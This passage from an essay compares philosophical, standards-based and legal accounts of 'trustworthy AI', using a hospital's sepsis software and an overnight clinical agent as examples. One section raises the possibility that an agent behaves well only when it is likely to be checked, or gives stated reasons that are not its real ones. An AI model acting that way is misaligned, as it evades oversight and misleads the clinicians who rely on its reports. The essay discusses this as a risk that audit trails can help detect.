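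The choice of account also affects how a hospital should treat its staff's trust. If trust means no longer checking, as Ferrario and colleagues and Nguyen suggest, raising doctors' trust in the software means getting them to check it less. The hospital would need evidence that it is safe to leave the software unchecked. If trust means handing over discretion, the hospital should specify which decisions it is handing over. On Nickel's account, it should ask whether there are good reasons for doing so, whether the clinicians know those reasons, and whether the authority has proper limits. In his example, managers secretly use a clinical application to compare doctors' performance. A doctor who would object if she knew has given her trust based on a false understanding of the application's purpose.

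The philosophers disagree less about who must answer for a failure. If the overnight agent fails to do what it said it would and the patient is harmed, Ryan, Hatherley, Al and Nickel would all direct the doctor's complaint to people or institutions. Even if Starke and colleagues are right that AI systems have intentions in a weak sense, the patient's family would gain little from a complaint against the agent. A developer therefore cannot accept less responsibility on the grounds that its system is a proper object of trust. On Nickel's account, it owes the doctor more because it invited her trust.

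## If an AI system can be trustworthy, what would make it so?

Sceptics such as Ryan think the sepsis software can be reliable but not trustworthy. Other philosophers and computer scientists accept that an AI system can be trustworthy but have not agreed on what would make it so. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of a discussion among institute leaders at George Washington University, finds no widespread agreement on what "trustworthy AI" means, even though governments around the world have adopted it as a goal.

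Governments and companies usually describe trustworthy AI with a list of features, such as fairness, accountability and transparency. *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (Purves, Sturm and Madock, 2024) objects that the people who write these lists do not explain why a system with those features deserves trust. Without an explanation, a hospital cannot tell whether a list leaves something out, or whether every item on it matters for sepsis software. Philosophers have proposed several explanations, but they disagree about what makes something trustworthy and whether the trustworthy thing is the software, the people who made it, or the two together.

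### Doing what the system is for

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp start from a general account on which people and machines are trustworthy if they are disposed to meet their obligations. For example, someone is trustworthy to pick up the children from school if they are disposed to meet their obligation to do so. Trustworthiness comes in degrees because this disposition can be stronger or weaker. How strong it must be for us to call someone trustworthy without qualification depends on the context.

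Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, argue that software has obligations because it has a function, even though it has made no promises. The function of the heart is to pump blood, so there are facts about how a heart should work, such as how fast it should beat, and these facts don't depend on the heart having goodwill. In the same way, software for detecting sepsis should warn of sepsis, and it is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do so.

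An artefact can get its function from what its designers intended or from its history, which is whatever earlier examples did that explains why people still make them. When the two differ, Simion and Kelp give priority to history. Suppose a vendor designed its sepsis software to ignore patients over 80 because their readings set off too many false alerts. The software does what its designers intended, but hospitals buy such software because earlier products caught sepsis in the patients hospitals actually have, many of whom are old. The software therefore fails to meet its obligations and is not trustworthy.

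Dong-yong Choi objects that having a function does not oblige anything to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion reply that the obligation applies only when the thing is working normally in normal conditions. A satnav that nobody ever installs in a car guides no one, but it has not failed in its obligations. By the same reasoning, a loose cable that blocks an alert does not make the sepsis software less trustworthy. The doctor also needs the cable to work, so trustworthy software is not enough for her.

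J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raise the more serious problem that a system can perform a harmful function well. The function of YouTube's recommendation system is to keep people watching. It might do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and it would then seem to be maximally trustworthy on the function account. Carter considers limiting the account to systems whose function is to represent the world accurately, as diagnostic software does. But this would exclude useful systems with other functions, such as AlphaCode, which writes computer programs.

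Kelp and Simion accept that the recommendation system is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, because that is not its function. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out a killing when the boss orders it. The killing is abhorrent, but it still counts towards his being a trustworthy gang member. Moral norms determine whether and how people should use the system, but in their view have no bearing on how trustworthy it is.

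This reply is consistent, but it makes the account less useful to the people who most need one. Suppose the hospital installs a program to free up beds, and it does so by picking out the patients least likely to complain about going home early. On the function account, the program is trustworthy at freeing up beds. But a patient who asks whether he can trust it wants to know whether it takes his interests into account, which the function account does not tell him. Kelp and Simion also defend their account on practical grounds. Some AI systems diagnose certain cancers much better than doctors do, and people who do not trust these systems will miss the benefit. The benefit to patients is a good reason to want them to trust good diagnostic software, and an equally good reason to want them not to trust the bed program.

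Nyrup proposes deriving an AI system's obligations from the norms that should govern the social practice it takes part in. The bed program does part of a doctor's job, so it would inherit some of a doctor's duty to consider the patient. Kelp and Simion think this gives moral obligations to too many things, since machines have also replaced people in factories and it is implausible that a factory machine is subject to moral norms. They seem right about factory machines, but Nyrup could limit the proposal to roles that, like deciding which patients go home and unlike welding, require weighing people's interests against each other.

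### Keeping a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines an AI model as trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain that contract. A contract here is a specification of what people trust the system to do in a given context. It can be stated, like a vendor's claim that its software detects at least 85% of sepsis cases, or implied, like a hospital's expectation that the software will not send patient records to advertisers. The idea comes from Hawley's and Tallant's work on trust and commitment.

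On this account it makes no sense to ask whether software is trustworthy without saying for what. The sepsis software might detect cases very well and leak records, in which case it is trustworthy to the first contract and not to the second. The context also matters. Suppose the software detects 90% of sepsis cases in younger patients and 70% in older ones, and consider two wards that each have 100 cases:

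- On a general ward, 80 of the cases are in younger patients and 20 in older ones. The software detects 72 + 14 = 86 of them, so it keeps the vendor's contract.
- On a geriatric ward, the proportions are reversed. The software detects 18 + 56 = 74 cases and breaks the contract, although nobody has changed anything in it.

The elderly man with the chest infection should not be reassured even on the general ward, because the software misses three in ten cases among patients like him. He needs a contract specifically about older patients, and the software is not trustworthy under an 85% contract of that kind on either ward.

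According to Jacovi and colleagues, trusting a model to be correct means trusting that information about when it is likely to be right is available, rather than trusting its overall accuracy. They use a more extreme example, in which a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right half the time, no better than chance. An explanation of how the model works then reveals that it is right more often for some groups of people than for others. The model's accuracy hasn't changed, but its users can now better anticipate which answers are correct. If Jacovi and colleagues are right, a vendor that tells doctors where its software is weak can make the software more trustworthy without improving its predictions.

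Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, calls the full collection of contracts that a system has to uphold its "trustworthiness profile". The profile of the sepsis software might include a minimum detection rate, a maximum gap between age groups and a limit on how long the system may be offline. Ferrario also gives each system a trustworthiness level, which can change over time. In a toy example where the only contract is to keep accuracy above 90%, the level τ at time *t* is:

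- τ(*t*) = 1 if accuracy is at least 90%
- τ(*t*) = 0.5 if accuracy is at least 70% but below 90%
- τ(*t*) = 0 if accuracy is below 70%

A medical AI system's trustworthiness can fall when patients or treatments change, and developers retrain the model to restore it. Ferrario describes a company that sells the same tool for detecting small bone fractures to two hospitals. One hospital retrains its copy often, on varied and carefully chosen data, and evaluates it rigorously. The other retrains rarely, on smaller datasets, and does not validate the results properly. The two copies start out equally trustworthy, but after some time the first hospital's copy is more accurate and robust than the second's.

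Ferrario concludes that the two copies are no longer the same system. Even if a hospital rejects this conclusion, a good test result for one hospital's copy may be weak evidence about another's. The single level is also less informative than the profile. Ferrario allows that two parcel-sorting machines may differ in accuracy and safety but have the same overall level. The overall level may be enough for sorting parcels, but a hospital would want to know which contracts its software meets and which it breaks.

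A weakness of the contract account is that somebody has to choose the contracts. A vendor could promise only to flag patients with a temperature above 40 degrees, and its software would be perfectly trustworthy to that contract. The bed program would be trustworthy to a contract to free up beds, so the problem of harmful functions comes back. Jacovi and colleagues partly answer this by saying that people should make contracts explicit, that trust in a broad sense depends on many contracts, and that official guidelines are a good source of them. They also think the word "contract" implies that the developer is obliged to deliver what people expect, even when the contract is only social. But they accept that some expectations are hard to write down. Fairness, for example, has several mathematical definitions, but none captures everything people mean by the word, and no system can satisfy them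 all.

The word "capable" is also too weak when the system is an agent. The overnight agent may be capable of paging the deputy but not do it, perhaps because it judged another task more urgent. The doctor needs an agent that *will* page the deputy in the circumstances the contract covers, which is closer to Kelp and Simion's idea of a disposition. With that change, the contract account gives "trustworthy for this purpose" a clear and testable meaning, but it leaves open which contracts the hospital should insist on.

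### Reliability plus values

In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) ask what "trustworthy" adds to "reliable", rather than starting from a theory of trust. They answer that a trustworthy system is reliable and also has ethically relevant features, such as fairness, reasonable transparency and respect for people's autonomy. They take these features from the European guidelines on trustworthy AI, in which accuracy is only part of one of seven requirements.

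Zanotti and colleagues give the example of software that detects skin cancer from images. In tests, it performs as well as doctors or better. But some of these programs did significantly worse on dark skin, and it is virtually impossible to work out how they reach a particular diagnosis. It may also be unclear who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis, or how much a treatment plan should depend on the software. A program with these problems could have an excellent average score and still not be trustworthy.

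The sepsis software might fail in the same way. Suppose it detects more than 85% of cases on every ward, but misses far more cases in one ethnic group because the vendor had few of that group's records to train it on. Jacovi and colleagues would say that the software meets its contract on detection and, if it also has a contract on fairness, breaks that one. For Zanotti and colleagues, fairness is required whether or not the vendor promised it, so the software is untrustworthy.

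One objection is that this stretches the word too far, since we don't judge a friend's trustworthiness by criteria such as algorithmic transparency. Zanotti and colleagues reply that trust in people and trust in AI are different notions with a common core. In both cases, reliability is necessary but not enough, and the person who trusts is vulnerable and wants some guarantee beyond a good record. In their example, a colleague holds a rickety ladder while someone climbs it. The colleague's moral obligation not to let the climber fall on purpose gives the climber some assurance. Zanotti and colleagues think that values built into an AI system provide a similar assurance. They do not extend the idea to lifts and thermostats, because AI systems act more independently than these devices, are harder to understand, and increasingly make or shape decisions that greatly affect people's lives.

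The comparison with Jessie is not entirely convincing. Jessie would be to blame for letting go, because the obligation is Jessie's own. If the software is fair, the vendor's engineers made it fair, and whether it stays fair on the ward is a matter of performance, like accuracy. The assurance therefore seems to come from the engineers and whoever checks their work. Zanotti and colleagues consider keeping the word "reliable" and adding ethical standards, but they worry that this would make ethics look like something designers can settle by technical means, and so take responsibility away from people. Calling the software "trustworthy" does not obviously avoid that risk.

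Purves and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by modelling trustworthy AI on trustworthy institutions. They treat an AI system as a complex, distributed system that is part of a larger institution. Such a system is trustworthy if it has three features:

1. It is competent at the task it has been given.
2. It responds to the facts that matter morally in the decision.
3. It publicly provides evidence that it does both.

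The account also covers only systems that help someone decide whether a person qualifies for some beneficial or harmful treatment. Under this account, other systems are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. The limit is meant to exclude mere tools without requiring a trustworthy system to be a full moral agent.

If the hospital uses the sepsis software to help decide who gets the last intensive care bed, the account clearly applies. The software should predict accurately who will get worse. It should also factor in a patient's refusal of intensive care and ignore the patient's wealth. A thermometer only supplies a number for such decisions, so the account doesn't cover it.

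The limit is harder to apply to the overnight agent. When the agent refuses to give a patient's results to a relative, it is deciding whether the relative is entitled to them, which looks like a decision about who qualifies. When it pages the deputy an hour later, it is not obviously making that kind of decision. It would be strange if the doctor could call the agent untrustworthy for showing the results to the wrong person but not for failing to page the deputy. Purves and colleagues could say that failing to page only makes the agent unreliable. That distinction works for simple tools, but it is awkward for agents that do many kinds of work in one night.

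The requirement to publish evidence is also open to question. Kelp and Simion imagine a joker who plants misleading evidence that a thoroughly trustworthy person is untrustworthy. It would be wrong to trust her given that evidence, but she is still trustworthy. Software might likewise be trustworthy before anyone has published a test of it. The requirement makes more sense for the hospital. An institution that decides who gets a bed owes the public some evidence that it decides well, and we could reasonably call it less trustworthy if it kept that evidence secret.

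### Competence and alignment

An assistant that acts on someone's behalf can be good at its job and still serve the wrong person. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a report written mostly by Google researchers, defines advanced AI assistants as agents that people can talk to in ordinary language and that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. The overnight agent fits this definition.

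*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, argues that users are justified in trusting an assistant, or its developer, when it is competent and aligned with them. Competence corresponds to what Mayer and colleagues called ability. Alignment partly takes the place of benevolence and integrity, but an assistant can be aligned with a user without caring about anyone.

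Suppose the overnight agent reads blood results accurately and always pages the right person, but the vendor charges the hospital for each page and has set the agent to page at the slightest change. The agent is competent but not well aligned with the doctor, whose deputy is kept awake all night for no reason, or with the patients the tired deputy will see in the morning. A test of how well the agent reads blood results would not reveal this, because the problem comes from how the vendor makes money. Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence about the developer's organisational practices and governance by third parties, as well as the assistant's design.

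It is often unclear whom an assistant should be aligned with. The doctor wants few pages, the patient wants a cautious agent, the relative wants to see the results and the hospital wants to save money. Gabriel and colleagues argue that assistants have to respond appropriately to the competing claims of users, developers and society. They should follow principles that suit the domain and come from fair deliberation in society, including laws, norms and ethical standards. A hospital already has many such principles, such as confidentiality rules that cover whether the agent may show the relative the results. But if no rule covers how many unnecessary pages are worth one early warning, "appropriately" gives the agent little guidance, and two people who accept the account could disagree about whether the agent is trustworthy.

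An assistant can also seem aligned when it is not, because people may trust it for its appealing manner, which is not evidence of alignment. PromptRiskDB, an online collection of AI risks, describes how people form emotional bonds with AI systems and come to trust them, sometimes even when they know they are talking to a machine. Developers may encourage this by trying to make their assistants as appealing as possible.

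In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) develop the account for agents that people depend on for knowledge. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which builds such agents. They define an epistemic agent as one that pursues goals, such as finding out the truth, without continuous human input and changes what information is available to others. An agent that runs experiments, writes news reports or summarises medical research would count. They argue that a trustworthy epistemic agent must be competent, falsifiable, epistemically virtuous and aligned with people's epistemic goals.

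Besides knowing facts, a competent agent should be able to distinguish what is established from inference, opinion and speculation, and explain why experts disagree. It should also keep its knowledge consistent as the world changes. If it learns that there is a new pope, for example, it should update what it says about the views of the Catholic Church. Because agents increasingly get information from other agents, it should check where that information came from and warn the user if any step along the way looks wrong.

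An agent is falsifiable if it presents its claims so that others can prove them wrong. Marchal and colleagues want agents to provide an audit trail on request, much like the methods section of a scientific paper. The trail would describe what evidence and tools the agent used, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and what would invalidate its conclusion. Suppose the doctor comes out of the operating theatre at four and asks the overnight agent why it did not page anyone. A falsifiable answer would be that it read the results at one and at three, that both potassium values were within the limits she had set, and that it would have paged her deputy if either had been higher. She could compare this with the laboratory's records and her own instructions, whereas an answer like "the patient appeared stable" would give her much less to check.

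The epistemic virtues are truthfulness, intellectual humility, and a willingness to pursue accuracy and change one's mind. Marchal and colleagues do not ask whether the agent has beliefs or motives, because it serves the same purpose as an honest and humble expert if it reliably behaves like one. Ryan would point out that an agent could merely imitate these virtues, but the doctor mostly needs it to admit what it does not know.

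A more worrying possibility is that the agent behaves well only when someone is likely to check, or gives reasons that are not its real ones. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out can be a plausible justification for an answer it had already reached, so they ask for explanations that are faithful as well as readable. The word "reliably" in principle rules out an agent that is honest only when observed, but the hospital still has to find out whether its agent is like this. An audit trail helps if it refers to records that the agent cannot alter, because the doctor can then check the agent's claims independently.

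Aligning an agent with people's epistemic goals is difficult even with one user, because a person's goals can conflict. The doctor wants to know in the middle of the night whether to worry about a result, but she also wants to stay good at interpreting results herself over the years. Marchal and colleagues favour agents that support people's reasoning rather than replace it, for example by asking what the user thinks of a draft before offering to finish it. Most doctors would find that irritating in an emergency, so a trustworthy agent would have to judge when to teach and when just to answer.

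Marchal and colleagues do not propose a single goal for society as a whole, because groups disagree about what counts as good evidence and whose knowledge should be included. They suggest that people might at least agree on procedures to ensure that the systems we get our knowledge from are transparent, accountable, open to revision and not controlled by one organisation. These conditions go well beyond what a hospital could test before buying an agent. They accept that measures aimed at the model are not enough alone, and argue that the institutions around an expert, human or artificial, also help to make the expert trustworthy. Scientists, for example, are more credible because their work is peer reviewed and because dishonesty can end their careers.

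### The makers and the network

Some philosophers, including Sutrop, go further and say that trust in AI is trust in the humans behind it. On this view, the sepsis software is trustworthy only in the sense that the people who designed, tested and installed it are. But good makers do not guarantee a good product, as with Nguyen's climbing rope. If the vendor's engineers did everything right and the software still missed sepsis in patients with a rare condition that nobody knew about, the doctor would have a reason to stop relying on the software for those patients, but no reason to trust the engineers less.

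Network accounts are meant to cover both the people and the software. In *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026) start from the legal and philosophical view that only people can trust or be trusted, and extend the idea to technology by analogy. They conclude that trustworthiness is a property of a network of relations, in which humans still play a fundamental role, rather than of the artefact alone.

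*A Network Account of Trustworthy AI* (Song, 2024) offers an alternative to theories that make trustworthiness less human so that it will fit machines. Song thinks that trustworthiness requires goodwill, which current AI lacks. But AI systems are always part of a network that includes people, who can have goodwill. As Kelp and Simion summarise the view, we can and should trust a network if the parts capable of goodwill are trustworthy and the other parts are reliable.

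This account best fits the elderly patient, who trusts the hospital to look after him. For his trust to be well placed, the doctors, technicians and vendor's staff must be trustworthy, and the software, laboratory equipment and cables must be reliable. The loose cable therefore counts against the network, although it did not count against the software on the function account.

Kelp and Simion object that a network can be unjust even when nothing is wrong with any of its parts. Suppose the ward that treats most of the city's poorest patients has to share a laboratory with three other wards at night. Its blood results arrive late, so the software's alerts do too, and more of its patients die. Everyone means well and all the equipment works. On Song's account the patients can and should trust this network, which seems wrong. Kelp and Simion also doubt that moving trust from the software to the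 network helps explain betrayal, since it is no easier to see how a network could betray someone than how software could.

The natural reply is to assess the network as a whole as well as its parts. *Beyond the algorithm* (Song, Savulescu and Dunn, 2026) revises the network account using "lexical threshold-based multidimensional utility analysis". In ethics, a lexical threshold is usually a minimum that has to be met before anything else counts. If equal access to timely treatment were one of the thresholds, the hospital would fail to meet it, and the accuracy of the software would not make up for that. Much would depend on who sets the thresholds and how, which is also the main difficulty for the contract account.

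Another objection is that trusting a network differs from trusting the technology in it. *Trustworthy AI*, a text from Cambridge University Press that shares its title with Kelp and Simion's paper, compares confusing the two to thinking that trusting a prison system means trusting a prisoner. A hospital could be trustworthy because it does not trust its software and has a nurse check every patient by hand. Song could answer that the software has to be reliable too. But then a doctor looking at an alert would learn nothing from being told that the network is trustworthy, because she needs to know how reliable the software is for this patient. The contract account is more useful to her for that.

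So the accounts are less opposed than they look, because they suit people who have different decisions to make. A doctor deciding whether to act on an alert needs to know which contracts the software keeps. A patient who cannot see the software needs to know whether the hospital as a whole will treat him properly. And a hospital that is buying an agent has to ask whose interests it serves, which an accuracy figure will not reveal. The accounts do sometimes give different verdicts on the same system, because they count different things as failures:

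| Account | What counts as a failure of trustworthiness | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The system is not disposed to do what systems of its kind are for | The software ignores patients over 80, as its designers intended |
| Contract | The system cannot maintain a particular contract in a particular context | The software detects 74% of cases on the geriatric ward, where the contract requires 85% |
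| Value-based | The system is unreliable, or is reliable but unfair, needlessly opaque or disrespectful of autonomy | The software detects enough cases overall but misses far more in one ethnic group |
| Institutional (decisions about who qualifies) | The system is incompetent, does not respond to morally important facts, or provides no public evidence | The software helps to allocate intensive care beds and takes no account of a patient's refusal |
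| Competence and alignment | The assistant or its developer is incompetent, or serves interests that conflict with the user's | The agent pages too often because the vendor charges for each page |
| Epistemic agents | The agent is incompetent, makes claims that nobody can check, is dishonest or overconfident, or undermines people's own understanding | The agent explains its decision not to page by saying only that the patient "appeared stable" |
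| Makers | The people behind the system do not deserve trust | The vendor hides poor results on older patients |
| Network | A person in the network is untrustworthy or another part is unreliable; if the network as a whole also has to meet minimum standards, it falls below one | A loose cable stops an alert, or one ward's results always arrive late |

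## What do standards and laws mean by "trustworthy AI"?

Standards and laws mostly list what trustworthy AI requires and leave the philosophical dispute aside. The most widely cited texts are the guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019, a risk framework that a US agency published in 2023, and a one-line definition from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. A vendor could cite any of them in a brochure for its sepsis software, but each would commit it to different things.

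### Three official definitions

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 to produce ethics guidelines and policy recommendations (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text in April 2019. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (European Commission, 2019) describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, with robustness covering its social environment as well as its engineering. The group also set out seven more specific requirements, which it considered equally important.

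The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops measurement standards, also lists seven characteristics, but it specifies how they relate. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, "valid and reliable" is the base for the others, because a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy. "Accountable and transparent" relates to all the others. NIST describes trustworthiness as a matter of degree that is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", so excellent accuracy could not make up for poor security.

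ISO and IEC's 2022 vocabulary, ISO/IEC TS 5723, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A note lists characteristics such as accuracy, privacy and usability, but only as examples, because which ones matter depends on the product and its setting. This definition is close to the contract account, with the stakeholders' expectations as the contract. NIST takes several of its component definitions from the same vocabulary, including those of accuracy and robustness.

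The table compares the three texts, and its last column shows what a hospital would have to examine to check each item.

| Topic | EU guidelines (2019) | NIST framework (2023) | ISO/IEC examples (2022) | What the item mainly describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working correctly and safely | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe | Accuracy, reliability, robustness, safety | The system |
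| Withstanding attacks and faults | Technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient | Security, resilience | The system |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy | The system and the organisation |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | None | The system and the organisation |
| Openness | Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency | The system, the organisation and the user's experience |
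| Answering for outcomes | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability | The organisation |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | No separate item | Controllability | The organisation and the user's experience |
| Ease of use | No separate item | No separate item | Usability | The user's experience |
| Effects on society and nature | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate item | None | Neither the system alone, the organisation nor the user |

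All three cover performance, safety, security, privacy, transparency and accountability. The ISO/IEC examples omit fairness, so under that definition software has to be fair only if its stakeholders expect it to be. Only the European group made effects on society and the environment a separate requirement. *The EU AI Act and the Wager on Trustworthy AI* argues that policymakers should prioritize this requirement because no single group can assess the impact of AI.

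The mixture in the last column means that different qualities need different checks. A hospital can test the software's accuracy on old patient records, but it would have to look at the vendor's procedures to check accountability and watch doctors at work to check usability. Checking openness requires all three methods. NIST separates what happened in a system (transparency), how it reached a decision (explainability), and why it did so and what this means for the user (interpretability). A doctor may be able to see from a log exactly when an alert appeared and which readings triggered it, but still not know what to do about it.

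### When two requirements conflict

A list of requirements is little help when meeting one makes another harder to meet. NIST warns, for example, that techniques for protecting privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can affect fairness.

Suppose the vendor wants its software to start from the right baseline risk for each group of patients, and asks the hospital how many patients in each group had sepsis last year. Everyone already knows how large the groups are. To prevent anyone from working out whether a particular patient had sepsis, the hospital adds random noise to each count before sending it. It uses differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect the result. If *D* and *D′* are two sets of records that differ in one patient's record, *M* is the procedure that adds the noise, and *S* is any set of possible results, the procedure has to satisfy:

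P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*)

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, changing one patient's record can make a result at most about 1.11 times as likely, so the result reveals very little about that patient. Because one record can change a count by at most 1, the hospital can meet the condition by drawing its noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. The average size of the noise is 1/ε, which is 10 patients at ε = 0.1 and 1 patient at ε = 1.

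| Group | True sepsis rate | Rate if the count is off by 10 (ε = 0.1) | Rate if the count is off by 1 (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large: 500 cases among 10,000 patients | 5% | 4.9% to 5.1% | 4.99% to 5.01% |
| Small: 10 cases among 100 patients | 10% | 0% to 20% | 9% to 11% |

The noise is equally large for both groups, but an error of ten patients hardly matters in the large group and is as large as the whole count in the small one. At ε = 0.1, there is about an 18% chance that the noise will subtract ten or more. The vendor would then conclude that nobody in the small group gets sepsis, although their true rate is twice that of the large group.

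Raising ε to 1 mostly solves the accuracy problem, so patients in the small group get better predictions. But it also weakens their privacy, because a result can then be up to 2.7 times as likely with one version of a patient's record as with another. Collecting more records would also help. With 200 cases among 2,000 patients from the small group, an error of ten would move the rate only from 10% to 9.5% or 10.5%, even at ε = 0.1. But the hospital may not have that many patients from the group, and getting records from elsewhere means asking more members of a small group to share their data.

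None of the three texts gives the right value of ε. NIST accepts that an analysis like this one can reveal a trade-off but not how to resolve it, and asks organisations to make a transparent decision that they can justify. The European expert group asked developers to reason about and document such trade-offs, and not to go ahead with a system in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. The ISO/IEC definition depends on what the hospital's stakeholders expect, but even one patient may expect both secrecy and early treatment. Two vendors could therefore choose different values of ε and both call their software trustworthy. To compare the products, the hospital would need to know each one's ε and how well it works for the small group.

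### From trustworthiness to trust

The European expert group wanted trustworthy AI partly so that people would use AI. It warned that if AI systems and the people behind them were not demonstrably worthy of trust, fewer people might use AI and society would lose the benefits. In its glossary, the group notes that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines, and it extends the aim beyond trust in the system itself to include trust in everyone involved in building and running it.

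In the executive summary of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST similarly expects managing risks to make AI more trustworthy, and this in turn to build public trust. NIST also expects transparency to increase confidence in a system, because it assumes that people see AI as risky when they cannot make sense of its output.

Understanding an AI system better can raise or lower a person's confidence in it. A doctor on a geriatric ward who learns that the software misses more cases in older patients should have less confidence in it. NIST notes that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair. Transparency should therefore raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones, but a government that measures only uptake would record lower trust in a bad system as a failure.

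ISO and IEC require only that somebody can verify whether a system meets expectations. They do not promise that people will then trust it. But expectations are attitudes, and advertising can change them. If a vendor's brochure leads doctors to expect 95% detection, software that achieves 86% fails to meet their expectations, though it might have met them if the vendor had promised less.

### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

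The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, made some of these ideas legally binding. Under Article 1, one of its purposes is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". It defines dozens of terms, including "risk", but not "trustworthy".

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the EU treats AI as trustworthy when its risks are acceptable. After reviewing research on trust in public institutions and their use of AI, they conclude that trust depends on much more than risk. In an earlier working paper (2022), they call equating trustworthiness with acceptable risk inadequate and warn that people's trust in AI systems may not match how trustworthy the systems are.

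According to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), Laux and colleagues also object to the Act's technocratic approach, in which developers assess the risks and so in effect decide what is trustworthy. They would involve the public more. How many missed sepsis cases are acceptable, for example, is partly a question of values, and the vendor's engineers have no special authority to answer it for the patients.

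The risk from using a system can be acceptable even if the system isn't trustworthy. Suppose the sepsis software misses 14 of 100 cases on a general ward, but nurses examine every patient by hand and find most of the 14. The remaining risk may well be acceptable, but only because the nurses don't trust the software. The reverse is also possible, since a surgeon who offers a dangerous operation and is honest about the odds can be entirely trustworthy.

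Laux and colleagues wrote about the proposed Act, but the final text partly supports them. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The provider initially makes that judgment. Whether a system must meet the Act's detailed requirements depends mainly on how risky legislators thought its type of use was, and a minimal-risk system faces almost none of them.

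But acceptable risk is not enough for a high-risk system to comply. Articles 10 to 15 add requirements on data quality, documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A vendor whose software kept no logs would break the law even if everyone agreed the risk was acceptable. The Act's preamble ties a "high level of trustworthiness" to these requirements and recalls the expert group's seven non-binding principles. The charge of conflation is therefore too strong for the high-risk rules, though it is a fairer description of how the Act sorts systems into risk classes.

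The criticism that the EU has a poor theory of trust is harder to answer. *Beyond trustworthy AI* points out that the Act aims to promote the uptake of AI but sets no explicit goal for trust between people or in institutions. *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust* argues that trust in health care also depends on personal interactions and on how people perceive the intentions behind a technology. It proposes a Bill of Rights for AI to address this. Such a bill might give the elderly man with the chest infection better reasons to trust the hospital, but only if someone tells him that the software exists.

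### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Most of the Act's rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but the ones closest to a definition of a trustworthy system have not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which the service updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

- **2 February 2025:** the first prohibitions began to apply.
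- **2 August 2025:** rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, began to apply.
- **2 August 2026:** most remaining rules began to apply, and enforcement started.
- **2 December 2026:** further prohibitions, which the Omnibus added, began to apply.
- **2 December 2027:** rules for high-risk uses on the Act's own list will apply.
- **2 August 2028:** rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate will apply.

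The sepsis software would probably count as a medical device, so the last date would apply to it. Until then, a vendor that calls it "trustworthy" in the Act's sense means that it plans to meet the Act's requirements.

Missing standards are one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, according to European Parliament Research. The others were still under development, including a planned "AI trustworthiness framework" on matters such as human oversight and accuracy. A vendor of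 sepsis software can therefore follow the published standard fully even though no one has settled how accurate the software must be.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only bought itself time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little could also object to the delay, because patients will wait longer for the protection.

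The American framework is changing as well. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", but the framework may still be meant for ordinary software. On its web page *Super intelligence* (2017, updated September 2026), NIST uses the term for its general work on AI research, testing and standards. The draft's logo keeps the four activities of the 2023 version: govern, map, measure and manage risks.

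The White House instruction shows how much official definitions depend on politics. If a new edition put less emphasis on how software performs for different groups of patients, the sepsis software might come closer to meeting the official definition of trustworthy AI even if its code stayed the same.

### A marketing story, a buzzword or a useful vague word?

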